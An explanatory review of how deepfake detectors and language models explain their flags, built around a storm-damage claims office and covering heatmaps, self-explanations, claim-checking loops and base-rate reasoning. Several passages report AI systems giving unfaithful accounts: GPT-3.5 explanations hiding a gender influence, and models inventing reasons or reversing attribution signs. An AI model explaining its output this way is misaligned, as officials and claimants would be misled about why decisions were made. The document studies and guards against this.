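Some tools use several models to turn a heatmap into text. In *From Prediction to Explanation*, Tariq, Woo and colleagues (2025) describe DF-P2E, a tool they built for investigators, journalists and other people without technical training who need to know whether a picture of a face is a deepfake. A detector produces a score and a Grad-CAM heatmap. A captioning model describes the face with the heatmap overlaid. A multimodal model then rewrites the caption for a particular kind of reader, using the picture and sometimes the heatmap as well.

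One of the captions describes bright yellow and red over the eyes, forehead and nose, and green and blue over the outer cheeks and chin. This is a reasonable description of the colours, but it doesn't mention what is wrong with the eyes. Other captions mention flaws, such as a blurred cheek. Tariq and colleagues trained the captioning models partly on heatmaps paired with people's notes about visible flaws, such as warped eye edges. A model trained this way can learn to write "warped" whenever the heatmap highlights an eye. The word then comes from what annotators noticed in other pictures, and the detector may have reacted to something else in this one.

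Tariq and colleagues scored the captions by comparing their wording with reference captions. They also asked six non-experts to rate the complete output from 1 to 5 for usefulness, understandability and "explainability". The averages were 4.5, 4.0 and 4.0. Explainability meant whether the explanation captured the reasoning behind the model's output, which the raters could not know. The raters saw the picture, heatmap, caption and rewritten text together, so the ratings do not measure what the text added to the heatmap.

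One participant praised the analysis of "the altered features, like the yellow eyes (from GradCAM)". This participant may have mistaken the heatmap's colour for a flaw in the face, though the remark is ambiguous.

Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that six participants are too few to generalise from, that Grad-CAM is not always faithful, and that the language model may write plausible falsehoods. They describe the heatmap as Grad-CAM applied to the detector's final convolutional layer, but they also call the detector a transformer, so it is unclear which of the many adaptations catalogued by Wall and colleagues they used.

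*LayLens* (Narang, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a technical text instead of a heatmap. A detector called FakeShield marks regions that may have been altered and writes an explanation full of terms like perspective anomalies and resolution artefacts. A second model, Qwen-VL, uses this explanation and the picture to write a short, plain version for each region, with an emoji. It also writes an editing instruction, which an image editor follows to produce an estimate of the unaltered picture. For the storm photograph, that estimate might show an intact roof, and an officer could easily mistake it for a photograph from before the storm.

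Fifteen people, eleven of whom already knew what deepfakes were, tried LayLens on ten pictures each. They preferred the simplified text to the technical one in 65.3% of cases, and reported that it took less mental effort in 81.3%. They rated the simplified text significantly easier and clearer, but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.30). With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in perceived accuracy.

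Afterwards, 80% of participants felt more confident about spotting deepfakes, but Narang and colleagues did not report testing whether participants had become better at it. AI had altered every picture in the study, so the results can't show whether an equally simple text would have convinced people when FakeShield had wrongly flagged a genuine photograph, which is the case that matters most to an honest claimant.

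Rewriting cannot recover information that an earlier step lost. If the technical text is wrong about the roof, Qwen-VL can detect the error only from the photograph, but its instructions are to simplify the text. The simplified text may also lose a caution, because simplifying tends to remove phrases like "possibly consistent with".

### Words from the detector's own channels

TextCAM gets its words from inside the network whose output it explains. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, start with the network's feature maps, which they call channels. For each channel, they find the training images that activate it most and least. They then convert these images to lists of numbers with CLIP, a model that places pictures and words in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". The direction in this space that best separates the two groups of images represents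 the channel's meaning. TextCAM adds up the directions:

$$T = \sum_j w_j\,a_j\,p_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight that Grad-CAM or a similar method gives channel $j$, $a_j$ is the channel's average activation in this picture, and $p_j$ is the channel's direction. The program then picks a few words from a fixed list that together come closest to $T$, with a penalty for near-synonyms.

The two feature maps in the earlier Grad-CAM calculation had weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and both had an average activation of 1.25. Suppose the first channel's direction lies near "smooth" and the second's near "grainy". Then $T$ is 0.625 times the first direction minus 0.5 times the second, and the program would probably choose "smooth", a detail the heatmap could not show an officer.

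Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with computer-drawn scenes containing a red or blue cube or ball. They trained two outputs on top of the same network, one for shape and one for colour. For a red ball, the two heatmaps were almost identical because both covered the ball, but TextCAM produced "ball" for the shape output and "red" for the colour output. For each output, it chose the right word from a list of six on all 100 test images.

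In another experiment, they created a shortcut by training a shape classifier on scenes where 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. When they switched off the channels most useful for recognising colour, accuracy on scenes with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, but the heatmaps hardly moved, so someone who had only the heatmaps would have missed the change.

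It is unclear how well this would work for a detector of AI-generated images. The detector may rely on faint regularities between neighbouring pixels that have no everyday name and that CLIP may not represent. The program would still pick words from its list, so an officer could see "rough" or "weathered" only because they were the closest available. Any fault in the weights also affects the method's output, and Zhao and colleagues found the weights less stable in some transformers. They did not test the words on users.

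### Models that explain their own answers

The municipality could skip the heatmap and ask a multimodal model whether the photograph is fake and why. The same model then gives both the verdict and the explanation. Researchers call such an explanation a self-explanation.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model's explanations leaving out a factor that influenced its choices. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and ran the question 100 times. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

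Their method generalises this comparison. Another language model changes one fact in a question at a time, and the researchers measure how much the answers shift. They then check whether the explanations most often mention the facts that shift the answers most. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave misleading explanations on some medical questions. These models are old, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

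A tester could try something similar on the storm photograph by saving it in another file format. If the verdict changed and the original explanation was about roof texture, that explanation would have left out something that affected the verdict.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is an opinion paper whose first author works partly at the Dutch police's AI lab. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues describe self-explanations as highly plausible and "questionably faithful". They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and generates the explanation the same way as any other text. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, because a language model may rely on what it learned in training and give the same answer after the relevant words are removed.

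They still see a use for self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, and for language models to put the output of more faithful explanation methods into words. For the second use, they recommend restricted prompts, a fixed output structure and a step that verifies the text.

### Fluent text can carry less information

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares several of these approaches by how well the text helps a reader predict the model's answers. Three language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each would answer a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The table shows the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

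| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Template naming the most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

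A stiffly worded template that quoted a whole sentence helped far more than a fluent rewriting of the attribution, probably because the quotation keeps the evidence word for word, while a one-sentence paraphrase drops details.

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the doubts about self-explanations, because Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. Most of its value probably came from facts about the passage, with a smaller part specific to Llama. In the storm case, the officer would similarly learn more about roofs than about the detector from such a text.

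This study used a language model as the reader and text as the material. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results would match those from human readers.

### Errors in text written from attributions

For tables of data, researchers can count errors because they can check every statement about a feature against a number. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, counted errors in texts explaining four models' predictions about loans, staff turnover, school results and law school. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models received each person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP contributions, and wrote a text addressed to that person.

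The researchers measured three kinds of accuracy. *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values, such as a loan of 48 months, that are correct. *Sign accuracy* is the share of features for which the text gives the right direction, for or against the person. *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the text puts in the right order of importance. The table gives percentages over all four datasets.

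| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

These rates are per feature, and each text covers three features. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's texts would contain at least one wrong direction (1 − 0.986³), compared with about 64% for GPT-4o mini. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower. The calculation also skips features for which the text gives no clear value, sign or rank, so vague wording doesn't raise a model's error rate.

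In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models did this with more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term *plausible falsehood* for a reasonable-sounding statement that contradicts the attribution.

In the staff data, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This is wrong about the prediction model, though it may be sensible as a general view of employees.

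A similar reversal could happen in the claims office. The fraud model might learn that households with several earlier claims are less likely to be cheating, perhaps because inspectors have already visited them. A weak language model would probably still list the earlier claims as grounds for suspicion, and an officer would find this believable.

Sometimes the input contained no reason for the decision, and the language model generated a false one. Pupils were sent to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing reached 10%, so some were sent even though all three of their main features pointed towards passing. Both Mistral models described some of these features as risks, writing "you've faced challenges in the past" to pupils who had never failed a class. In some cases GPT-4o mini even changed the facts, writing to employees who had job offers from elsewhere that they had received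 few.

This should worry any office that flags cases at a low threshold, because the officer expects a reason for every flag and a language model can write one even when the attribution doesn't contain one.

GPT-4o mini also got the direction of the most important feature right less often for women (37%) than for men (70%), because more women than men in the staff data had one to five years of experience. Hiding gender, age and health from the language model did not solve this, because the error depended on experience. Hiding them also led GPT-4o mini to replace real values with false ones more often, in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6.

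Hiding such attributes did help with another problem. Claude often added a disclaimer that gender and race had played no role, and did so more often for non-white applicants to law school. Within the 250-word limit, texts with the disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

The two most expensive models made the fewest errors. A public office might prefer to run a small model on its own computers to keep claimants' data private, but the texts would then be less accurate. Van den Bulck and colleagues note this trade-off. Better models will probably reduce it, but an office should measure the error rate of the model it uses.

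*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) includes a full example of a generated explanation that contradicts the model's prediction data. The system predicts loan defaults and has a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters write the rationale. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked for a loan of $92,000, and the predicted risk was 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest contribution, at +0.33, but the text left it out. The text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, although all three had slightly lowered it. Age was not among the four main factors in the prompt.

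The prompt had followed common advice by listing only the main factors with their signs and telling the model to avoid jargon and numbers. The settings also removed randomness, but that only makes the model repeat the same mistake every time. The case shows that a careful prompt is not enough, though Pratama and Tseng stress that one case from one small model can't show how often such mistakes happen.

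### Extracting the claims and sending errors back

Since careful instructions don't guarantee an accurate text, the office needs to check the text after the model has written it. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks:

- every feature in the text was in the input
- every direction matches the sign of the attribution
- the text mentions the most important feature

If a text fails, the software shows a fixed template instead. These checks would have blocked the loan text.

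He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, send the errors back for correction. Their program works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the text and extracts the rank, sign and value of each of the four main features.
2. Ordinary software compares these with the SHAP table.
3. The program reports each mismatch, for example that the feature "savings" has an error in its value.
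4. The writing model revises the text, and the loop starts again.

He and Martens deliberately chose the worst of four batches, 100 texts written by an older DeepSeek model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checked and revised the texts, the number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. More detailed feedback did not help Claude. When the program also explained how to correct each error, 8 or 9 texts were still flagged as having errors after two revisions, although some of these were false alarms. Detailed feedback worked better for the other four language models. Llama 3.3 was clearly the weakest of the five.

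Adding a second reviewer to improve the flow of the text undid most of the gain. With this reviewer, 25 or 28 texts still had errors at the end. It suggested, for instance, grouping similar features together, which broke the order of importance, or reversing a feature's direction so that the text agreed with common sense. An office that asks a language model to "make this read better" after the check has passed could reintroduce errors in the same way, so the check should come last.

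He and Martens also examined why errors survived. Some attributions were counterintuitive, as when a lack of family support raised a pupil's predicted chance of passing and the writing model described it as a disadvantage. Other errors came from small wording choices. One text presented the features in the right order but introduced the last one with "most critically". The program's feedback was to reorder sentences that were already in order, so the text did not change.

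The checker also sometimes reported errors that weren't there, for example when a text described three influences as "slight", "minor" and "marginal", which are hard to put in order. Taking a majority vote among five language models improved the results for four of the five writers. Van den Bulck and colleagues, who used a similar extraction step, checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

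The fall from 30 to 3 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the checker that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors. A false statement that the checker missed in every round would count as a success. He and Martens did not look for such cases, citing earlier work that found none. They also count a value as correct if the text leaves it vague, so a writer could pass the check by replacing a wrong number with "many".

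### What a claim check cannot catch

All these checks compare the text with the attribution. They assume, as He and Martens state, that the attribution is itself faithful to the prediction model. This assumption is often doubtful for heatmaps. No version of Grad-CAM did better than a random map in the deletion test on Kuturin and colleagues' detector. A text could describe such a heatmap perfectly, pass every check and still be wrong about the system.

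Attributions for tables also have problems. Pratama and Tseng computed them with two methods, SHAP and LIME. The methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP. The four factors in the prompt made up, on average, only 72% of the total attribution, so the language model was not given the other 28%.

Even a faithful attribution can leave out something an applicant would want to know. Earlier defaults had almost no direct influence on Pratama and Tseng's system, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected them. An accurate text would mention the grade but not the defaults behind it.

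A program can check far less of what a text says about a heatmap than about a table. It could test the claim "the roof edge mattered most" by outlining the roof edge and calculating what share of the heatmap's total value lies inside the outline. In the small Grad-CAM example, the top left cell had a value of 1 and the cell below it 0.25, so the top left holds 80% of the total. But the heatmap contains no number to compare with "unnatural" or "typical of AI editing". A strict checker should therefore reject such phrases as unsupported, just as Pratama and Tseng's first check rejects a feature that was not in the input.

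### The storm-damage text, claim by claim

Suppose the municipality's language model writes a longer text: "This photograph was flagged at 0.92. The roof edge mattered most. The texture there is unnatural, which is typical of AI editing. Refuse the claim." The officer has the score, the heatmap and the photograph.

| Claim | Do the data support it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "flagged at 0.92" | Yes | Nothing |
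| "the roof edge mattered most" | Only if the heatmap has passed a deletion test | A test on this version of the detector, and preferably on this photograph |
| "the texture is unnatural" | No | Evidence that the detector used texture |
| "typical of AI editing" | No | A comparison with genuine photographs of torn roofs |
| "refuse the claim" | No | Everything about the damage and the municipality's rules |

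The first claim is a number that software can copy. The second combines a measurement, "mattered most", with a name the language model chose, "roof edge". The heatmap's blocks are coarse, so the red one may also contain some sky, a gutter and part of a tree. Rescaling makes some spot red on almost every photograph, so "mattered most" can be true even when the spot mattered very little.

"The texture is unnatural" might be a fair remark about the photograph. An officer can zoom in and form an opinion, but a roof that a storm has just torn open looks odd anyway. The sentence misleads mainly because it comes straight after the mention of the roof edge, so it reads as the detector's reason.

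"Typical of AI editing" is a claim about frequencies. Supporting it requires knowing how often this texture appears in edited photographs and how often in genuine ones. The score is labelled "probably AI-generated", and a detector with that label may not distinguish an edited photograph from a wholly synthetic one. The last statement is an instruction, and nothing in the score, heatmap or photograph justifies treating a flag as a ruling on the claim.

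A better text reports measurements. Suppose the office has run an occlusion test on this photograph, with the result used earlier, so that covering the roof edge lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.60. Suppose also that covering any other block changed it by no more than 0.05. The text could then read:

> The detector gave this photograph a score of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is not the probability that the photograph is fake. Covering the marked area lowered the score to 0.60, and covering any other area of the same size changed it by 0.05 or less. This test does not show what in the marked area the detector responded to. The detector does not assess storm damage.

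The officer could trace every number in this text to a measurement. A template can produce all of it, so the office would not need a language model. A person or a multimodal model could replace "the marked area" with a more specific name, such as "the left edge of the roof", which the officer can check at a glance.

The test might also turn out badly. If removing a random region lowers the score as much as removing the red one, the office should hide the heatmap and shorten the text:

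> The detector gave this photograph a score of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is not the probability that the photograph is fake. Tests did not find any part of the photograph that accounts for the score. The detector does not assess storm damage.

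## What an official can and cannot conclude from one case

A careful explanation makes clear that the score of 0.92 is not the probability that the photograph is fake, but the officer still cannot work out that probability. It depends heavily on how many claimants send forged photographs, and neither the score nor the explanation includes that number.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 households each send a photograph, and 20 of the photographs are forged. The system flags 18 of the forged photographs and 49 of the 980 genuine ones.

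| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are right. The system is good by most standards, catching 90% of forgeries and wrongly flagging only 5% of genuine photographs. But genuine photographs outnumber forgeries 49 to 1, so 5% of the genuine ones is more photographs than 90% of the forgeries.

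The flag is still useful. A flagged photograph has a 27% chance of being forged, compared with 2% for all photographs and 0.2% for unflagged ones. The office could check 18 of the 20 forgeries by sending inspectors to all 67 flagged addresses, but refusing all 67 claims would turn away 49 households that had sent genuine photographs.

The same system's flags would be right much more often in an office with more fraud. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs were forged, it would flag 180 forgeries and 40 genuine photographs, so 82% of its flags would be right. A supplier therefore can't tell the municipality how far to trust a flag without knowing the *base rate*, the share of all photographs that are forged. The municipality could estimate the base rate by investigating a random sample of claims, including unflagged ones.

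### Why 0.92 need not mean 92%

Developers often train detectors on collections that contain far more fakes than an office receives. Suppose half of the training pictures were fake, and that 92 of every 100 training pictures with a score of 0.92 really were fake. The odds of a fake at that score were then 92 to 8. In the claims office, where only 20 photographs in 1,000 are forged, the odds are much lower:

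$$\frac{92}{8}\times\frac{20}{980}\approx 0.23, \qquad \frac{0.23}{1+0.23}\approx 19\%$$

So the same 0.92 would mean a chance of about 19%, assuming the office's photographs otherwise resemble the training pictures. If they don't, the true figure could be higher or lower.

A system's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people and AI models on the kinds of photographs that come with insurance claims and consumer complaints. They collected 200 genuine photographs and made 1,200 synthetic counterparts with six image generators. Four multimodal models judged whether each picture was genuine and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence 5, but only 29% of the time at confidence 7. Most of the pictures were fake, but it called most of them genuine, usually with high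 confidence. A self-rating differs from a detector's score, but an official could easily misread either one as a probability.

A flag from one of the four models isn't conclusive, even though none of them called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake. Their true error rate on genuine photographs could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a model would wrongly flag about 15 of the 980 genuine claims. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, caught 58% of the fakes, so it would correctly flag about 12 of the 20 fake claims. More than half of its flags could therefore be wrong. To be reasonably sure that at least nine in ten flags are right, an office would have to test the model on more than 2,000 genuine photographs without an error.

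The absence of a flag can be very weak evidence that a photograph is real. Tan and colleagues also tried three older detectors built for AI-generated images, which caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. If the municipality's system caught only 9.2%, an unflagged photograph would be almost as likely to be forged as any other. In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2024) found that shrinking one generator's pictures cut the share a detector caught from 90% to 12.5%. An upload form that shrinks photographs could therefore make the system miss more forgeries.

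### Adding the heatmap

Suppose officers find the heatmap convincing for 80% of right flags and 70% of wrong ones. On average, 14.4 of the 18 right flags and 34.3 of the 49 wrong ones would have a convincing heatmap. If the officer finds the heatmap convincing in this case, the chance of forgery is 14.4 out of 48.7, or about 30%. If the officer finds it unconvincing, the chance is about 20%.

The heatmap barely changes the chance that the flag is right, because it looks convincing almost as often when the system is wrong. If it looked convincing for only 20% of wrong flags, that chance would rise to about 60%. An office that wants to know how informative its heatmaps are should measure how often they convince officers on wrong flags, not only on right ones.

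The 80% and 70% are invented, but people could realistically find a suspicious spot in a genuine photograph. Moeßner and Adel asked 200 people to judge pictures and say whether a particular area had influenced them. When participants called a genuine photograph AI-generated, they named a specific area 63% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, participants who rejected genuine receipts often pointed to creases and warped paper, which are normal for receipts.

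A tidy heatmap could even be a sign that the photograph is genuine. Moeßner and Adel's detector produced maps of its own output that clearly traced objects or edges in about 57% of the genuine photographs. For 70% of the AI-generated pictures, the map looked like fairly uniform noise. If the storm system behaved this way, a neat red line along the roof edge should reassure the officer. However, the detector wrongly flagged none of the 40 genuine photographs, so its results don't show what the maps look like on wrong flags.

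### Counting the same evidence twice

The text under the heatmap seems to give the officer another reason to believe the flag. But if a language model wrote it from the heatmap alone, it contains no new evidence about the photograph. The same heatmap would have led to the same kinds of text whether the photograph was forged or genuine, so the chance of forgery stays where it was:

$$P(\text{forged} \mid \text{flag, heatmap, text}) = P(\text{forged} \mid \text{flag, heatmap})$$

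An officer who treats the text as a second opinion can greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged photograph is forged. If they give it as much weight as a second, independent detector that also catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs, they would expect it to confirm 16.2 of the 18 right flags and 2.45 of the 49 wrong ones, and so put the chance of forgery at 87%. The correct figure is still about 30%, or 27% if the heatmap isn't convincing either way.

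If the officer reads the explanation before inspecting the photograph, they can repeat a mistake in the explanation because they already expect to see what it describes. It would be better to look at the photograph and write down a judgement first.

Economists call this error *correlation neglect*, which means treating overlapping pieces of information as if they were separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it for a person who combines their own information with an AI recommendation. More information never hurts a perfectly rational decision-maker, but it can make decisions worse for someone who misjudges the overlap. In a related model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person who trusts the AI more gains more from the new information in its advice but also loses more by double-counting. Both papers present mathematical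 models of the overlap between an AI's advice and a person's own evidence, and neither covers heatmaps with text. Text written from a heatmap overlaps with the heatmap completely.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information, but they also gave the predictions too little weight. So people who count evidence twice do not necessarily rely too much on the AI.

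Asking several AI models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, four models from three companies all missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures. If their errors had been independent, about 10% would have been missed by all four. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors.

### When a text does add evidence

A text adds evidence when it reports something from a separate source, such as the file's own records. Some image generators attach a signed record of a picture's origin, called Content Credentials. Suppose such a record names a generator in 30% of forged photographs and 0.1% of genuine ones, and that these rates are the same whether or not the system flags the photograph. Among the 67 flagged photographs, we would expect to find such a record in 5.4 forged ones and 0.05 genuine ones, so finding one would raise the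 chance of forgery to about 99%.

The absence of a record would lower the chance only from 27% to about 20%. Tan and colleagues point out that not every generator adds such marks and that people can remove them. Even a positive record can mislead, because an honest claimant may have used an AI tool to brighten a dark picture. That would make the 0.1% too low.

A second model that examines the photograph might also provide evidence, but if it receives the score or the heatmap, its remarks about the roof may only elaborate on the detector's flag. If the two models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

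The office's own records could also help. A statement such as "Inspectors confirmed 27 of the last 100 flags" shows an officer how often recent flags were confirmed, which the score does not, though it adds no new fact about this roof.

### What the officer may infer

The table applies when the officer's only information about the photograph is the score, the heatmap and a text written from the heatmap.

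| What the officer sees | What may be inferred | On what condition | What may not be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag with a score of 0.92 | This photograph deserves a closer look than an unflagged one | The office has measured how often flags are right among its own claims | That the photograph is forged |
| Red over the roof edge | Where to look first | The heatmap has passed a deletion test on this version of the system | Why the roof edge mattered |
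| Red over a date stamp in the corner | The system may have used an irrelevant cue | The same, and the stamp is unrelated to how the picture was made | That the photograph is genuine |
| No colour on the rest of the picture | Nothing | No test of the heatmap would be enough | That the rest of the picture is sound |
| A text that mentions the roof edge | Whatever the heatmap already supports | The text matches the heatmap | That a second source agrees |
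| All of these together | A reason to investigate | The office's rules allow it | What would change the result, what the claimant intended, or that there are legal grounds for refusal |

A heatmap cannot show why a region mattered because it shows where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information (Müller, 2024, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*). The reason may not fit into a sentence. Poletti and colleagues, who compared heatmaps with people's written reasons, suspect that detectors combine many small image features instead of picking out single flaws that people would name.

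The system may be using the date stamp as a shortcut, so the officer has good reason to report this to whoever maintains the system. But the photograph could be forged even if the system flagged it for the wrong reason, so the officer still has to settle the claim.

Claimants may want to know what would change the result, for example whether they should send another photograph. An official can't tell them from the heatmap. Even if covering the roof edge lowers the score to 0.60, a new photograph of the same roof will have different light and a different file history, so the official can only learn its score by running the system on it.

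The system also does not measure intent. A relative may have edited the picture only to make the damage easier to see. Whether that is grounds for refusing the claim depends on the municipality's rules.

The outcome of one case doesn't show whether the officer used the flag well. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because nobody can apply it until the right answer is known. They would instead ask whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than the person alone. By that standard, an officer who refuses a claim because a photograph has a 27% chance of being forged has decided badly, even if it turns out to be forged.

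### Whether the explanation lets the officer check the answer

Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer. In their example, an AI states that there is a way through a maze, and a person must decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding the path.

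An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight praise for the special effects. The highlights may correctly show what influenced the AI, but the reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible. Anyone checking the conclusion has to read the whole review to find out, so the explanation saves no work.

To support this, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five results where they judged that the explanation let the person check the AI's recommendation. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, which makes a pattern easier to find.

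Even in the maze example, a path that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's explanation is wrong, because there could still be another way through. In the storm photograph, a gutter that melts into the sky would be strong evidence of forgery, but if the roof shows no visible sign of forgery, the photograph could be genuine or a good fake. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) notes that genuine photographs rarely contain definitive cues, so an official is unlikely to find anything in one that would clear an honest claimant.

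An explanation can help people use information they already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses people who find it hard to work out what the evidence means or what to do about it, and finds that an explanation can improve their decisions without containing direct information about the right answer. For example, a heatmap might lead a roofer to notice a row of tiles that could not lie that way. But this requires some relevant knowledge. For people who have none, the paper concludes that the explanation would have to contain information about the answer itself, such as the probability that the AI is right. Most claims officers are probably closer to this second group when judging generated pixels.

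Another objection is that officials see hundreds of cases. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may gradually teach people what an AI can and cannot do. Officers in the claims office could learn this way only if they found out which flags were right. If the office simply refuses flagged claims, they will rarely find out.

A partial check can also be worthwhile. Fok and Weld think that a path covering 90% of the maze might save enough effort to help. A heatmap could save an officer from searching the whole photograph, but only if the officer can settle something by looking at the marked area.

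The argument also doesn't cover every use of an explanation. Developers can use heatmaps to find faults, and auditors may need to know how a system works even if knowing this doesn't help with any one claim. An office may not need an officer and the AI together to do better than either would alone. It may be satisfied if officers do better than they did before.

### How well people recognise AI-generated images

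Officers could use a heatmap to check the flag if they could reliably recognise a fake once they knew where to look. Tan and colleagues' study is the best test of this because its pictures resemble those in a claims office. In the study, 136 people without forensic training each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure". The table shows the errors for some of the categories.

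| Kind of picture | Genuine pictures called fake | Fakes called genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Environmental damage, including storms | 38.6% | 27.6% |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| All ten categories | 35.8% | 34.6% |

The image generator made an even larger difference. Participants recognised 93.0% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus as fake, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the same participants called only 35.8% of genuine pictures fake, so they could still tell Gemini's pictures from genuine ones a little better than chance. Generators have improved since the study, though.

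Other studies give very different figures, mostly because they used different pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged portraits correctly 54% of the time, after Pavão had picked out the most realistic fakes. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people were right 85% of the time, and the fakes came from models available in July 2025. Two thirds of the pictures in that study were AI-generated, so someone who always answered "AI" would have been right two thirds of the time. Accuracy fell with age and was lower on phones than on computers.

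Newer generators don't always make fakes that are harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five generators. Before training, accuracy on single pictures ranged from about 57% for StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, to about 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For GPT-5 it was 75% in one group and 82% in another. Training on the faults of one generator helped with GPT-5's pictures, while general training hardly did. Generator-specific training is harder for an officer to apply, because they don't know which generator a claimant might have used.

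How well people spot fake faces is also a poor guide to how well they spot fake roof damage. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from an online quiz and found that 62% were right. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. They were right less than half the time about photographs in which AI had replaced only one object. This is worrying for the storm case, where a claimant could enlarge the hole in the roof in a real photograph of the house. The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all genuine.

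*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts, the only public employees in these studies. Before training, the analysts correctly identified 72% of the pictures overall, but only 67% of the genuine ones. A 30-minute training session raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from genuine photographs, although the estimate for these was very uncertain. This is encouraging, but the pictures showed people, and lessons about hands and teeth won't help much with a picture of a roof. The generated pictures also came from generators available by 2024.

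Looking longer may not help either. Tan and colleagues' participants were right in 72.0% of their fastest answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% of their slowest, which took about two minutes. Pavão found that accuracy improved with viewing time, but his participants took only about 7 seconds on average. A few more seconds may help, but someone who is still examining the roof edge after two minutes probably can't resolve it from the picture.

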